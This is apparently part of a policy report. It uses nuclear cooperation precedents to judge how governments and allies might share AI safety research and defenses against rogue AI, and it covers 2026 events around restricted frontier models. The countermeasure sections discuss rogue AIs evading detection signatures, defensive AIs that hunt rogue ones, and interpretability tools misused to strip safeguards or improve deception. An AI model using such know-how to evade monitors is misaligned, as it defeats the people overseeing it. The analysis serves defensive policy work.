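The ban on passing information to a third country resembles originator control, but the first rule makes this a much weaker precedent for classified AI labs than it seems. The two countries discussed warheads for a decade without agreeing to exchange any classified documents. One permitted subject, unusually relevant to AI, was what to publish about warhead design. The two sides could study what was already public and recommend criteria for what else to publish, since both would suffer if a terrorist learned how to build a bomb.

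A parallel program in basic science had similar limits. According to a summary from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), the program covered only unclassified topics, avoided direct applications to warheads and was supposed to benefit both countries. Lev Ryabev, the Russian deputy minister for atomic energy, insisted on mutual benefit, saying that there would be suspicion if only one side gained.

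The work was useful. The Americans supplied protective equipment and railway cars, and the two sides developed containers that could keep nuclear material safe in a crash or fire. At a workshop in the Russian weapons city of Sarov in June 2000, scientists from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, explained how to use a common solvent to dissolve explosives that had stuck to other warhead parts. The Russian specialists said the United States had "given us a gift". But this was the only workshop on dismantling warheads, the subject the Russians had raised in 1992, and it took more than seven years to arrange.

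After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the two countries added counterterrorism to the exchange, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* counts more than 36 projects on that topic. By 2003, however, funding and the list of permitted topics were shrinking, and arguments over legal liability were holding up contracts. The agreement lapsed in 2005, but some of the work seems to have continued, since Ding dates the end of the exchange to 2007.

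Ryabev said that the joint research in physics and computing deepened his scientists' understanding and helped those who looked after the arsenal, but gave Russia no practical solutions for its warheads. The Russians believed that the Americans had promised them fast computers. The State and Commerce Departments blocked the sale, which the Russians resented for years. An AI network that offered outsiders its safety methods could face the same dispute over computing power, because large safety tests need the same chips as training a model.

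Nearly everyone who praises the exchange with Russia took part in it, and no one can count the accidents it prevented. But it provided equipment, it led to no known leak of warhead secrets, and there is no sign that it made Russia deploy its weapons more boldly.

### Proving a fact without revealing the design

Rivals sometimes need to check something that neither is willing to show. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle 100 warheads each. An inspector needs to know that a sealed container holds a real warhead and not scrap. A radiation detector could confirm this, but it would also record the kinds of plutonium inside and roughly how they are arranged, which are among a weapons laboratory's most closely guarded secrets.

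In 1989, the Soviet government let a team of scientists organized by an American environmental group hold a detector over a missile launcher on a cruiser in the Black Sea. The detector found the warhead, but it also gave the team clues about what the warhead was made of.

An information barrier gets around this by putting a computer between the detector and the inspector. Both sides agree in advance on a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than an agreed amount. The detector and computer sit in a sealed case. The computer compares the secret measurement with the agreed limits, turns on a green or red light, and then erases the measurement.

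The host has to be sure that nothing else gets out, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged the light. One way to satisfy both is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and take apart. The inspector can also test the device on an unclassified radioactive source.

The joint trials went reasonably well. In August 2000, American scientists showed Russian visitors at Los Alamos a device that checked a component from a real weapon for six agreed properties and displayed only whether it had each one. Russian scientists demonstrated their own device at Sarov in 2009. That same year, Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection in which Norway played the nuclear power and radioactive cobalt stood in for the bomb material. Their device also worked, and the exercise showed that a country without nuclear weapons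 could help design the test.

Under the warhead agreement, Russia and the United States each built a system for monitoring a warhead in its container, then swapped systems and tested each other's. Both systems worked and did much the same job. The Russian military also took part, which was rare, and tested the Russian system in storage, on a truck and on a train.

No arms control treaty has used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead. The simple kind can also be fooled, because a host could pass the test with enough plutonium of the right grade, even if it isn't arranged as a warhead. Comparing each object with a reference warhead is stricter, but the inspector must trust that the reference is genuine.

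The idea is attractive for an AI network because outsiders could check that the labs were doing only defensive work without seeing the defenses. But the nuclear version works because plutonium gives off radiation that no government can switch off, and a few simple measurements can distinguish a bomb's worth of it from scrap. There may be no comparable measurement for AI, since a defensive system and an offensive one may be the same file with different instructions.

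### How the exchange with China ended

China's weapons laboratories had wanted contact with the American ones since the late 1970s. In July 1994, the State Department authorized a formal program for scientists at the American laboratories to work with their Chinese counterparts. Hecker went to China that October and saw more of its weapons establishment than any American official had. He learned much later that China had conducted a nuclear test during his visit.

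Hecker's group concluded that China relied on careful handling, rather than warhead design, to keep its warheads safe. China did not seem to have ensured that a warhead would not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off its conventional explosives at one point. His hosts were interested in working on this, and he recommended it, but Washington refused. According to Hecker, the State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and a group from six agencies supervised every contact.

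Within those limits the program moved slowly but did some good. Workshops began in 1996. In June 1998 the two countries spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials and managers a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material. Hecker hoped this work would build enough trust to return to warhead safety.

The program ended because of a congressional inquiry into other matters. In 1998 a House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, and that October it widened the inquiry to spying at the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had approached the CIA in 1995 with documents showing that China had details of several American warheads, including the W88, one of the most advanced. The committee concluded that China had stolen the designs. The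 New York Times put the story on its front page in March 1999, and two days later Los Alamos fired a Taiwanese-born scientist, Wen Ho Lee.

Lee spent months in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious but says that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

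A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah was more careful than the Cox report. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and had probably saved time with it, most likely by using it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also advised against ending scientific contacts, which might help with safety, but Congress ignored this advice.

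There is little reason to think the exchange was the source of the leak. The informant came forward in 1995, when the Chinese and American steering groups were only starting to meet, and the joint projects did not begin until 1997. Earlier visits are harder to rule out as a source. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, note that independent experts disputed the charge that China used the program for spying. Hecker is not a neutral judge when he calls the program "the correct course", because he helped create it and it ended because of the Cox Report. But the dates support the narrower claim that the exchange did not cause the leak.

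China formally broke off the contacts. In 2004 it was ready to resume them if the Department of Energy stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, the official in charge, could get the Bush administration to agree to the first statement but not the second. Many Chinese had believed the Cox Report too, and it had humiliated the scientists who built China's bomb by suggesting that they were thieves. The program between the weapons laboratories never restarted.

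Civilian nuclear security cooperation between the United States and China continued. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and the two countries later opened a nuclear security training center near Beijing. Official cooperation there has since stalled too, though NTI (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts held unofficial talks at the center in July 2026.

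One of Hecker's observations weakens his own case. He believes the Chinese came less for particular facts than to learn how American laboratories trained people, checked their computer codes and combined experiments with theory. China later rebuilt its weapons complex along those lines. The exchange itself was small, and much of this knowledge came from students and scientists returning from American universities. But no rule about classified documents would have stopped this knowledge from leaving, and it may have been worth more than the warhead data. Sharing complicated safety technology requires sharing tacit knowledge, which visitors take home with them.

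### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

Unlike locks and containers, the technology that Ronald Reagan tried to share was threatening. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program intended to make nuclear missiles useless by shooting them down, partly with weapons in space. He soon began saying that the United States would share the results with the Soviet Union.

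The Soviet government saw the program as preparation for an attack, because an imperfect defense is most useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 10,000 warheads and the American shield can stop 2,000. If the Soviet Union attacks first, 8,000 get through, and the shield is nearly worthless. But if the United States attacks first and destroys 85 percent of the Soviet force, the Soviet Union has only 1,500 warheads left to fire back, and the shield can stop them all.

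Giving the Soviet Union the same shield would not have fixed this. Each side could then have stopped the other's weakened retaliation, so in a crisis both would have had a reason to strike first. Each would also have known exactly how the other's shield worked, and therefore how to get past it. Reagan tried to solve this by linking sharing to the elimination of all ballistic missiles, which would have removed the threat of a first strike. But that required Moscow to give up its main weapons in return for a technology that did not exist.

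At their meeting in Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan that he could not take seriously his offer to share missile defense technology. Gorbachev said the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery, so he did not believe it would give away its most advanced weapons technology. Reagan seems to have meant the offer, but few of his own officials expected it to happen, and a later president could have withdrawn it. The two men came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the missile defense program to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

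The United States' promise to share did nothing to calm Gorbachev, who could not check it and judged it by how the United States handled much less sensitive goods. China could judge a network of democracies the same way if the network promised to share its AI defenses while its members' governments restricted sales of advanced chips.

The alarm affected Soviet weapons less than one might expect. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who studied internal Soviet documents, found that Moscow approved a large package of programs in response, but that many were projects its designers had wanted anyway. Soviet experts then concluded that they could defeat the shield with cheaper measures such as decoys. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defense as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles. A defense that looks like an attack can wreck an agreement without setting off much of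 an arms race, at least when the rival decides that the defense won't work. A rival would have more reason to fear an AI defense that had visibly worked.

The United States and Russia found it easier to share missile warnings than interceptors. At the end of 1999, when both countries were worried about Y2K computer failures, Russian and American officers in Colorado monitored American missile-warning data together. The two presidents agreed in 2000 to set up a permanent center in Moscow, but it never opened, largely because of disputes over taxes and liability.

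### The exchanges nobody hears about

All these cases come from American accounts. Governments approved the exchanges in advance because they expected little harm, and participants could describe them later because the contents were unclassified. Refusals leave fewer records. The Chinese request for permissive action links is public largely because Agnew told an oral historian about it. An exchange that a rival used to steal something would also be counted as a success if nobody noticed the theft.

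The record therefore makes sharing with rivals look safer, and more like safety work, than it probably was. Hecker pieced together evidence of an exchange between the Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories from memoirs, institute websites and remarks by colleagues on both sides. It began in 1992 and, as far as he can tell, dealt mainly with the science behind nuclear weapons and much less with keeping them secure. It was still going in 2020, when the Chinese laboratory sent its Russian partners medical supplies for the pandemic.

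## What AI safety research gives away when it is shared

The first American nuclear locks were easy to share because a general description of them revealed almost nothing about the bomb. Some AI safety research is equally harmless to share. An agreed definition of an AI accident, for example, doesn't help anyone build a more powerful model. But a new training method might help someone build one, even if its inventors only wanted to make models safer.

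### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked what a country risks when it works on AI safety with a rival. Bengio is one of the 22 authors. Government guidance for academics covers such things as a foreign partner's identity and military links, but rarely the details of a particular technology. Bucknall and colleagues look at the research itself and name four risks:

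- The work could make the most advanced AI more capable, through spillover.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who estimate what an AI cyberattack could do to a country, for instance, need to know where its networks are weak.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides build together.

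They then rated four areas of research in which cooperation had already started or had prominent supporters.

| Area | More capable AI | Help to the rival | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
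| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. They rate well because the owner makes the claim first and the check only confirms or refutes it. Confirming that a company trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than finding out what data the company used. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see.

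Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors who visit a data center to check its chips may also learn how its owners guard it, and a rival that helps design the checking equipment could hide a way to cheat in it. Trials of radiation detectors that showed inspectors only a green or red light faced the same two problems. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in public and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

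Protocols are written procedures, such as those for reporting AI accidents or protecting model files from theft. They are the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments sometimes bend international standards to suit their own companies.

Infrastructure means shared computers and software tools. A computing cluster that two countries buy for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, although partners who share the machines have a better chance of noticing if this happens. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do, are sensitive when their subject is sensitive. For example, to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, experts have to write down what is difficult about making one.

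The ranking is plausible, but verification and protocols score well largely because they transfer little new knowledge. Rivals could probably run a network that did only this work, but it would not produce a defense against rogue AI. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate countermeasure research, and they leave the benefits of cooperation to later studies. Their ratings are based on expert judgment rather than measurements, and seven of the 16 are "minimal/moderate", so people could easily disagree about a particular project.

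### What friends could share

Partners can share more than rivals can. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI security institutes should give to similar bodies in other countries. Lara Thurnherr, who also worked on the Bucknall paper, starts with information that would be useful to share. She then asks whether it contains company secrets or other sensitive material, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. The answers sort it into three groups:

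- **Share by default ("No Brainers"):** lessons about running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
- **Decide case by case ("Gray Area"):** early research results, forecasts, detailed test methods, and test results for models that companies have already released.
- **Withhold for now ("High Trust"):** reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, test results for unreleased models, access to those models, and their files or training secrets. Trusted allies might still exchange some of this in pairs.

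The risk of sharing research depends as much on timing and detail as on subject. Test results for an AI model become less sensitive once the company releases it. A definition of what counts as an incident is safe to send to anyone, but a detailed account of a break-in at an AI company could show a thief how to repeat it.

The institutes also have to keep the companies' trust, because they need the companies' cooperation to see unreleased models. If a company's secrets turn up abroad, it may stop providing that access. Thurnherr expects this constraint to weaken if governments gain the power to compel disclosure, and she says the whole framework will need frequent revision.

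She also mentions that, even if nothing leaks, institutes that share everything may end up using the same methods and missing the same dangers. Bengio wants several labs partly so that they will try different approaches, and heavy sharing would make that less likely.

### How safety research makes AI more capable

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls spillover "capabilities externalities" and recommends that safety researchers report it alongside their safety results, because models tend to become more accurate anyway. If a new method makes a model more truthful only by making it better informed, the next generation of models might have improved just as much without it.

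The standard example is training on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that score well. Researchers developed this method as a step toward AI that does what people want, but an assistant that does so is also a better product. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment in late 2022.

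Estimates of how much training with human feedback sped up AI vary widely. One of the method's developers guessed that his work on it and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought that ChatGPT mostly revealed progress people had overlooked, and that similar products would have appeared soon anyway. A critic guessed that ChatGPT had roughly the same effect as $10 billion in extra spending on AI research, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback.

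Sharing tests for dangerous capabilities can help others build more capable models in two ways. First, to find out the worst a model can do, testers need techniques for getting its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" is useful for testers and also improves its work on many ordinary tasks. Second, the test itself can be used for training. If an institute shared 200 hacking exercises with a program that grades each attempt, a hostile developer could run its model on them thousands of times and train it to hack better using the successful attempts.

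Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, has influenced the design of new models. Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word after it will come next again. The designers of H3, a language model architecture from December 2022, drew on this work when looking for a less computationally demanding replacement for attention. Attention compares every word in a text with the others, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Designers of such replacements still test them on the skill that induction heads provide, as *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) does.

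More recent work uses such findings directly. Attention is divided among many small units called heads. *HydraHead* (2026) measures how much each of the 448 heads in a small Chinese model, Qwen3-1.7B, helps it find information in long texts. Only 29 were essential, and developers could safely replace 407 with a kind that needs less computation. In *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), researchers switched off the heads that retrieve information and trained the model on the contrast between the resulting answers and its normal ones. All four models they tried became better at handling long texts and no worse at other things.

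Interpretability research has helped improve AI models, but only to a limited extent. Skeptics note that few ideas borrowed from it have survived in larger models, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) finds that models designed to be easy to interpret usually perform worse on complex tasks. That may change, because a method that explains a model well enough to make it safe would probably also show how to improve it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that people could misuse interpretability tools more directly, by removing a model's safeguards or making it better at deception.

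*Safetywashing* (2024), one of the few attempts to measure the overlap between safety and capability, compares models' scores on alignment tests with their general ability and the computing power used to train them. (Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people intend.) The alignment scores largely rose and fell with the other two. Some labs may therefore be sharing capability research labeled as safety research, though a correlation between test scores can't show how much any particular paper helps a competitor.

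### Whether rivals would find it anyway

A common reply is that secrecy gains little because a competent rival will make the same discoveries. Training on human feedback, for example, was obvious enough that somebody would have tried it. Knowledge also crosses borders. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than those of any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the United States' main foreign partner in AI safety. China has also contributed to this exchange. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research lab in China introduced residual networks, which greatly advanced deep learning everywhere.

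But a rival that would have found a method anyway might have needed another year or more to do so. About two and a half years passed between the release of GPT-3, an early version of the language model behind ChatGPT, and that of ChatGPT itself, and few other companies used the time to build their own systems for training on human feedback. If a country that is nine months ahead shares a method that saves its rival three months, it loses a third of its lead. Smaller disclosures add up too, since ten that each save the rival a week shorten the lead by more than two months. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader cuts its precautions as its lead shrinks, so these months matter most when the race is close.

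Both sides' arguments have merit, and together they support delaying release more than keeping research secret permanently. If a rival will probably discover a method in six months, hiding it for six years achieves little after the first six months and keeps it from people who could use it for safety. This reasoning applies less to trained models, because a rival that understands the idea behind a model may still lack the computing power to build it.

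### What countermeasure research gives away

A network for countermeasure research would produce several kinds of output, some of which would remain more useful than others after a leak. The table covers six, including detection signatures, which are recognizable traces of a known rogue AI, such as a file it leaves behind or an unusual pattern of network traffic. The entries are judgments that extend the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues and of Thurnherr, and no one has tested them on a real rogue AI.

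| Output | What a friend gains | What a rival gains | Does a leak destroy the value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Early warning, and help in working out who or what is attacking | Clues to the victim's weaknesses | No, though a leak before repairs are finished invites another attack |
| Test results | Knowledge of which models are dangerous, without repeating the tests | A guide to what is possible and worth trying | No |
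| Test methods | The ability to test its own models | Ways to draw out dangerous skills, and a score to train for | Partly, because developers can train a model to pass |
| Detection signatures | The ability to spot a known rogue AI at once | Knowledge of what an AI must change to escape notice | Mostly, until defenders find a new trace |
| Patches for software flaws | Safer computers | Safer computers, and a clue to the flaw in machines without the patch | No, wherever people have installed the patch |
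| Defensive AI models | A working defender | A frontier model with hacking skills, and a chance to practice against it | Largely, if the rival or a rogue AI learns to beat it |

Incident reports are the type of safety research a state has most reason to share with a rival. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, because the international response depended on it. A government that mistakes a rogue AI for a rival's hackers might retaliate against that rival, so both governments benefit if they can compare evidence quickly. An incident report can help with this without revealing how the victim's systems work.

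A rival government such as China's presumably wants to catch rogue AIs too, so a detection signature loses little value just because its officials have read it. The signature loses its value if they store it carelessly and a rogue AI finds it, or if they want to hide an AI of their own. A recipient's computer security therefore matters at least as much as its friendliness.

A software patch can't stay secret for long, because it protects only the computers it is installed on. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that the patch repairs. Secrecy is useful until the patch is released, and after that the defender's best protection is to distribute the patch quickly.

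### Whether the defender has to be stronger

If defensive AIs have to be smarter than rogue ones, as Bengio believes, the network's main product would itself be a frontier capability. Thurnherr thinks institutes should withhold model files from their wider network and share them with a few trusted allies at most, but Bengio's labs would have to share them routinely.

A contest between AIs depends on more than intelligence, although Bengio argues that people facing an enemy smarter than themselves will logically want help that is also smarter. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer points out that a rogue AI might have to get computing power from hijacked devices, while a defender could use whole data centers. Defenders can also decide which programs may run on their own machines. In the 2026 incidents, a public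 registry's ordinary security stopped a model's malicious package, though only after some machines had run it.

Pursuing a rogue AI across other people's computers is harder. The defender would need to get into unfamiliar systems, respond as its opponent adapted, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that people might not be able to control a defender independent enough to win. He considers two kinds of AI tool, one that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power and one that would hunt it down and delete it. Both seem more promising to him than shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, but he calls them highly speculative.

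Bengio's claim therefore seems stronger for pursuit than for protection. A network that concentrated on monitoring and repairing its members' own computers could be useful without owning the world's most capable AI, and would have much less to lose in a leak. It would help little against a rogue AI that was running on unprotected machines. Vermeer also recommends planning with partners before a crisis, so that each country can act quickly on its own territory. Sharing such plans would give away far less than sharing the defensive AIs.

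### Telling defense from offense

Some of the network's outputs, such as patches, would do little to worsen the security dilemma. A patch is easy to recognize as defensive because no one can attack foreign systems by repairing their own software. But a lab that finds a flaw can use it as a weapon until the software's owners fix it. Outsiders could therefore learn something about the network's intentions from how quickly it reports flaws, although they would not see any that it kept secret.

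Monitoring tools that run only on their owner's computers are also mostly defensive, but a hunting AI is not. Vermeer lists advanced offensive hacking ability as its first requirement, because it would have to break into computers and stay there. An army preparing to attack another country's networks would want the same ability. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, calls for AI that can actively fight malicious AI, and another government could reasonably wonder what else that AI might be used to attack. Vermeer sees the most extreme form of this problem in nuclear explosions meant to disable a rogue AI, which would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

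A model can be used for hacking even if nobody built it for that. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably backed by the Chinese state, in which AI agents running on the company's own commercial model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Inspectors who had examined that model beforehand would have found a capable programming assistant, not a purpose-built hacking tool.

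An inspector would ideally have a mathematical proof that a defensive AI could act only within agreed limits. Bucknall and colleagues include formal verification, which produces such proofs, among the subjects rivals could study together, but they judge current methods inadequate for language models and complex AI agents. Checking how much computing power the labs use is more realistic. A low limit on computing power would reassure outsiders that the labs were not trying to build the world's most powerful AI, but Bengio's labs could not accept one if their AIs had to outperform every rogue AI.

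## How governments share AI safety work now

Most of what governments are known to share about AI safety is material that Thurnherr would give to any friendly country, such as testing software and advice on good practice. Unreleased models are more sensitive. Allies have had access to some of them, but through private companies, and in September 2026 the American government interrupted that access by making a request to two of the companies.

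### The network of AI institutes

The widest channel for sharing AI safety work is a network of government bodies that test AI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

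In July 2026 the members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference, and companies and civil society groups also attended. The members showed one another their testing tools, discussed why AI agents are hard to evaluate, and presented their first joint guide to good practice. The British institute published the guide on its website, where anyone can read it, including the Chinese government.

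The members also run joint tests. In the first round, in November 2024, several institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, partly to learn why different testers get different results from the same model. Later rounds covered more languages and AI agents. Testing a public model lets institutes check each other's methods without exposing a company's secrets, which is probably why ten members with different interests can agree to do it. But if the tests find a danger, it is too late to keep the model from people who have already downloaded it.

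### British and American testers

In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their AI safety institutes would test models together and consider exchanging staff. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them, and published their findings on the models' skills in areas such as biology and hacking.

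Each institute got the models from the companies, so neither government had to give the other anything secret. This avoids most of the problems of originator control, but it makes Britain depend on the companies' continued cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on being useful, and its tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

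American testing has since moved closer to the intelligence agencies. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The NSA has a key role in the program, which uses classified test standards. The agency's deputy director wants it to have access to all AI models but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA has exchanged secrets with its British counterpart for decades, so its involvement could make classified sharing between the two countries easier while leaving the open network with less to discuss.

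### Military and intelligence channels

AUKUS, a defense partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, is best known for its plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, but it also covers AI. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries' forces used drones and ground vehicles to find and track military targets. They swapped AI models between the countries' machines and retrained some of the models while the drones were flying. These were small, specialized models for recognizing targets, and no country had to share a frontier model or a method for controlling one.

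Companies also share AI with allied militaries. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI gave the alliance access to its most advanced cybersecurity model and helped NATO operators build and deploy AI agents in a November 2026 exercise. Using a model this way teaches an ally what the model can do, but not how the company built it or where its safeguards fail.

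On June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies jointly warned that frontier AI would "fundamentally" change both attack and defense within months. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the five steps they recommended to organizations: cut unnecessary connections, repair software faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. This is ordinary security advice that AI has made more urgent. The agencies presumably compared evidence before they agreed on the timescale, but the statement gives only their conclusions.

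The agreement that most resembles Bengio's proposal is between Britain and Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on October 13, renews a 2024 partnership between their institutes. The two governments promise to work on common security standards and hold regular exchanges about what frontier models can do and how to test them. They will also share more information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

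That phrase puts some AI safety information into a system that already has cleared staff and rules against passing secrets on. But the agreement does not mention joint research on countermeasures or access to unreleased models, and the two governments commit only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Such a system is also better suited to sharing reports than to sharing methods, which would depend much more on the staff exchanges.

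### Mythos and the June export controls

Companies and the American government restricted the most capable models several times in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at hacking for a general release. It set up Project Glasswing to give selected cyber defenders controlled access and an advantage over attackers. According to Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), the US government forced Anthropic on June 12 to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the government had acted over a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) that worked only in limited cases. It restored access on June 30, after reaching an agreement with the government.

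The US government had used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic could not release its latest models to any foreign national. Such a rule applies equally to British and Chinese government testers. It was apparently in force on June 22, when the American cybersecurity agency and its four partners warned that they had only months to prepare for AI-powered attacks.

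Hersman blames the confusion on a lack of standard procedures and of facts that both sides could see. She argues that the government and the company made up the rules as they went along, in what she calls a "pickup game". She proposes a permanent center where the two would combine what they know about threats. Her case is stronger for biology than for hacking. Cybersecurity already has organizations that pass warnings between government and industry, at least when the information is unclassified, but there are none for biological threats from AI, and much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified. If the US government finds it this hard to tell an American company what it is worried about, sharing the same information with several foreign labs will be harder.

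### The September request

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

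On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). President Trump met British Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the United Nations the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

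Stan quotes two reasons that a senior American official gave Politico. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. It also wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and the official described this as standing policy for all new frontier models.

The first reason makes sense for a model that can find unknown software flaws. If Mythos 5.1 could break into a system that American agencies depend on, the agencies would want to repair the system before anyone else could run the model, which might leak even from a careful ally. The reason makes less sense for the September 22 models, because once they were on sale, attackers could buy access too, and withholding them from British testers protected little. The claim about policy is also hard to reconcile with the institute's history of testing American models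 before release, unless the policy was new.

The leak argument has a further weakness. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, as saying that the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from British testers removes only one of the smaller risks, because the largest is theft from the companies themselves.

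This was formally a request, but it came from a government that had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market three months earlier. Anthropic appears to have complied. OpenAI declined to say whether it had.

Britain's public response was mild. An official confirmed the report, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's model. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, lobbied the Americans in private. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request and that the institute could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented when Reuters asked.

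Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by September 9, so the gap for its best model was at least a month. Either way, the interruption was far closer in length to Ukraine's week without American intelligence in 2025 than to New Zealand's long freeze.

As of early December there was no public sign of a new restriction, but access was still voluntary. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on November 30, Burnham asked the companies to be open about risks and offered them independent testing by the institute, but did not announce a power to require it. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

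The same day, the government published a letter from the institute. The letter said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). British testers can make such judgments only if they keep their access to the newest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should offer more than pre-release tests, and suggest research on verifying claims about AI and tracing what AI agents do. Expertise that the Americans could not easily replace would give Britain more protection against another cutoff, as its listening posts once did.

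### Joint declarations

In the same week as the American request, a group of smaller powers asked for more sharing in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which appeared on September 21. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries, plus the European Commission, as signatories. They included the leaders of Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

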